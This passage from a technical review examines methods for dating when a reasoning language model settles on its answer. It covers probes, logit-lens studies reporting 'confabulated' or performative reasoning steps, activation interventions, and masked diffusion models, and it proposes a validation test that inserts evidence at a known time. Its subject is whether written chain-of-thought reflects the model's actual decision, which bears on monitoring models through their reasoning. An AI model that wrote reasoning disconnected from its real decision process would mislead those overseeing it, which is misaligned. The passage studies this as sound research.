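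Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on random labels to check that their probes weren't solving the task themselves, and it performed at chance. But no classifier can learn to predict new answers from random labels, even if it is capable of solving the questions, so this control can't rule out the problem. A better control uses several traces of the same question that end in different answers. If half end in B and half in C, a forecast from the question alone can be right only half the time, and any higher accuracy must come from the trace.

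The probe may also be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B had to choose among several named candidates. In 353 correct traces, they read the activations just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, when the text hadn't yet named the right one. The same kind of probe, trained separately on each target, identified the candidate about to be named 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. The final answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion, with accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens before to 85.7% one token before.

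To check that the probe could have found the final answer, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for that answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7%. The probe could therefore detect that kind of signal, though it could have missed an answer that the model encodes in another way.

The result was reversed with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. Han and colleagues used a probe that read the whole trace, and tested it at points where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. The probe beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points when predicting the final answer and by 23.0 when predicting the next mention. Before the text mentioned any option, the probe was already 40.2 points above the baseline for the final answer. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct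 one 11.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply solving the questions. The model, task and type of probe all differed from those in the first experiment, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

A probe that passes this control detects more than the next word, but it may still only forecast the answer. To find out whether the model uses what the probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Han and colleagues' method changed none of 400 answers, even when they applied it where the model gives its answer, so the test was uninformative. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) did change answers by pushing activations in a direction identified from those before the reasoning began. But the push continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have acted on the answer directly. Stopping the push before the answer would separate this direct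 effect from any effect through the reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains a probe on the results of an intervention. It copies the activations from a point in the reasoning into a run without reasoning, and trains the probe to predict whether that run then gives the right answer. On average, 17% of the copied states led to the right answer for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B. This kind of probe can identify states that contain enough information to produce the right answer, but it can't show whether the model would keep that answer.

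Information that a probe can read from activations may also have little effect on what the model does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b choose moves in a small grid world. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the model explicitly settled on a move in its text, the forced choice had already stabilised, a median of 523 tokens earlier. A probe could estimate how decisive the model was from the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens. But pushing those activations towards a target move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. Replacing the activations of all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the target move in at most 20.8% of cases.

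Changing the text had a much larger effect. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence endorsing the model's second choice, the forced choice switched in 62.5% of cases even where the model had been at least 95% sure of its eventual move. They forced the choice straight after the sentence, though, so the model might have returned to its original move if it had kept reasoning.

### Nine models and an ambiguous mismatch

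*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026) compared activations with written reasoning in nine open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven reasoning test sets. It used the logit lens rather than a trained probe. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to get token probabilities. The study counted a model as committed at a step if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it.

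These two labels agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. The study sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping categories and called 58.0% of them "confabulated" steps, described as text written after the answer had stabilised.

The definition doesn't support that description. A mismatch counts as confabulated if the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02, whether that probability is high or low. A step can therefore qualify when the model mentions the right option while considering it and that option's internal probability stays near zero, even though the model hasn't committed to an answer. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces in which the internal answer was not at least two steps ahead of the text. In a sample of 1,704 confabulated steps, the average probability was 0.85, so some do follow an early answer. But 58.0% isn't a reliable estimate of how many.

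The 61.9% also needs a baseline. If the correct answer first appears 70% of the way through a trace, a lens that never detected anything would agree with the text at 70% of steps. The MMLU-Pro scores are also odd, at about 0.9 for four models and 0.25 or lower for the other five. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B and 32B models scored 0.90 and the 14B model scored 0.19. That gap looks more like an effect of answer format or tokenization than a difference in when the models decide.

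A second decoding method, Patchscopes, agreed with the lens at about three-quarters of steps. At nearly all the others, only Patchscopes found the answer. The paper therefore calls the lens conservative, but when the lens misses an answer that the text has already stated, it creates a mismatch between the lens result and the text.

The study also removed the answer's direction from the activations, which changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases. That figure comes from 20 questions, at the most effective of several removal strengths. At high strengths, some outputs became repeated fragments, so a changed answer may reflect general damage.

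The paper's stated limitations are that it reports the strongest effect, that its categories overlap, and that the lens may miss answers spread over several tokens. It also reports that agreement was lower where reasoning improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42, but the correlation was +0.09 when ProsQA, a graph-planning test, was excluded.

### Models that record when they write the answer

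Masked diffusion language models are a useful test case because they don't have to write from left to right. They start with a row of blanks. At each step, they predict a token for every blank they are working on and permanently fill in the predictions they are most confident about. Researchers can record the step at which the model fills each position, so they know exactly when the answer became permanent.

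Kim and Choi (2026), in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, compared that step with an earlier one. In their October study, an answer stabilises at the first recorded step from which the model's top candidate for the answer position always matches the answer it finally writes. This is the last-change rule again, but it needs no forcing prompt. They tested LaViDa, which answers questions about images, with 128 positions and 64 steps:

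| Test set and setting | Answer stabilises | Answer written | Reasoning still unwritten when the answer stabilises |
|---|---|---|---|
| V*Bench | Step 6.4 | Step 23.7 | 89.4% |
| M³CoT | Step 0.9 | Step 7.6 | 98.1% |
| ScienceQA | Step 1.9 | Step 12.1 | 96.2% |
| V*Bench, in blocks of 8 positions | Step 53.8 | Step 56.0 | 1.7% |

In the last row, the model had to complete each block of eight positions before starting the next. The recording has no candidate for the answer until the block containing it becomes active, when nearly all the earlier text is complete. The same model on the same questions therefore appears to decide much later, partly because observation starts later. Kim and Choi recommend separating the wait for the first observation from any changes after it. Forced answers can also make a decision appear later than it was if the first cut comes late.

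The answer can't change after the model writes it, so any method that dates the decision later than that step is wrong. But the recording doesn't set an earliest possible date. A candidate answer that is stable from the start might be a decision, a bias toward one answer letter, or the answer to a question that needed no reasoning. A no-reasoning baseline is therefore as necessary here as for other models.

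Some recordings also don't capture the order of every token. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) found that the public model DiffusionGemma writes about 13 to 26 tokens at once, so their order within a batch is unknown. Not all diffusion models answer first, either. In *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), two LLaDA models wrote most of their reasoning after the answer on short MATH responses, while Dream-7B usually wrote the answer last.

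An answer can even be settled while its position is blank. In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) gave three diffusion models the facts needed to answer 150 multiple-choice questions, but only at step 20 of 32, after the models had written their answers. At step 24 they erased either the answer alone or both the answer and the reasoning, then let the models fill in the blanks. Accuracy was 55.6% when they erased only the answer and 96.7% when they erased both. The old reasoning had evidently kept the models from correcting many wrong answers. The effect varied, and one of the models, Dream, showed almost none when it had to write short answers in its own words.

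### Evidence that arrives at a known time

Liao and Li's paired runs suggest how to validate a method for dating decisions. Runs that differ only in the evidence they receive are identical until that evidence arrives, so no earlier measurement can distinguish them. Researchers can build the same property into a task for an ordinary reasoning model.

Suppose a problem gives the accounts of four shops with different profits and asks for the profit of one shop, without saying which. The model can work out all four. After a set number of tokens, the researcher inserts a tool result that names the shop, chosen at random. Until then, no method can predict the final answer more than 25% of the time. The test could run as follows:

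1. Generate the trace up to the insertion and make four copies. Name a different shop in each, and let the model finish. Vary the insertion point between problems, and report how many traces ended before reaching it.
2. Date the decision in every copy without telling the method where the insertion is. Any date before the insertion is wrong.
3. Check the readings from before the insertion. A forced answer or probe prediction made there is the same for all four copies, so it can match only one of four correct endings. A higher score means that later information has leaked into the measurement.
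4. Repeat the test with problems that leave more work to do after the insertion. The dates should move later.

Common dating rules would fail this test. If every forced answer before the insertion is one of the four profits, the last of them will match the ending by chance in about a quarter of traces. The last-change rule will date the decision too early in those traces, even if every later answer is right. With ten cuts before the insertion and independent, evenly spread guesses, dating by first appearance will be too early in 94% of traces (1 − 0.75¹⁰), because the eventual answer will have appeared at least once by chance.

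Requiring high confidence helps only if the model is unsure before the insertion. If it confidently gives whichever profit it calculated last, a confidence threshold will fail too. Free continuations avoid this problem if each one redraws the shop at random. Each answer then comes up about a quarter of the time, which correctly shows that the outcome is still open.

The insertion sets only the earliest possible date, so a method that always picked the last token of the trace would pass. To catch dates that are too late, researchers can look for the point at which new evidence stops affecting the answer. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* estimated the moment of commitment from neural activity in animals, then confirmed that evidence presented after that moment had little effect on the choice.

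The same test works on a trace. If evidence added after the proposed date changes the ending as often as evidence added before it, the model wasn't committed at that date. If added evidence stops changing the ending well before the proposed date, the date is too late. The added evidence should be weak, like the motion pulses in Kiani and colleagues' experiment, because a strong correction could overturn even a settled answer. The shop problem is unsuitable here because one message decides it, so a task that combines many small clues would work better.

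A method that passes this test may still fail on ordinary questions, where nothing as obvious as a tool result marks the change. Researchers can make the test harder by putting the shop's name in the middle of a long tool result full of irrelevant figures.
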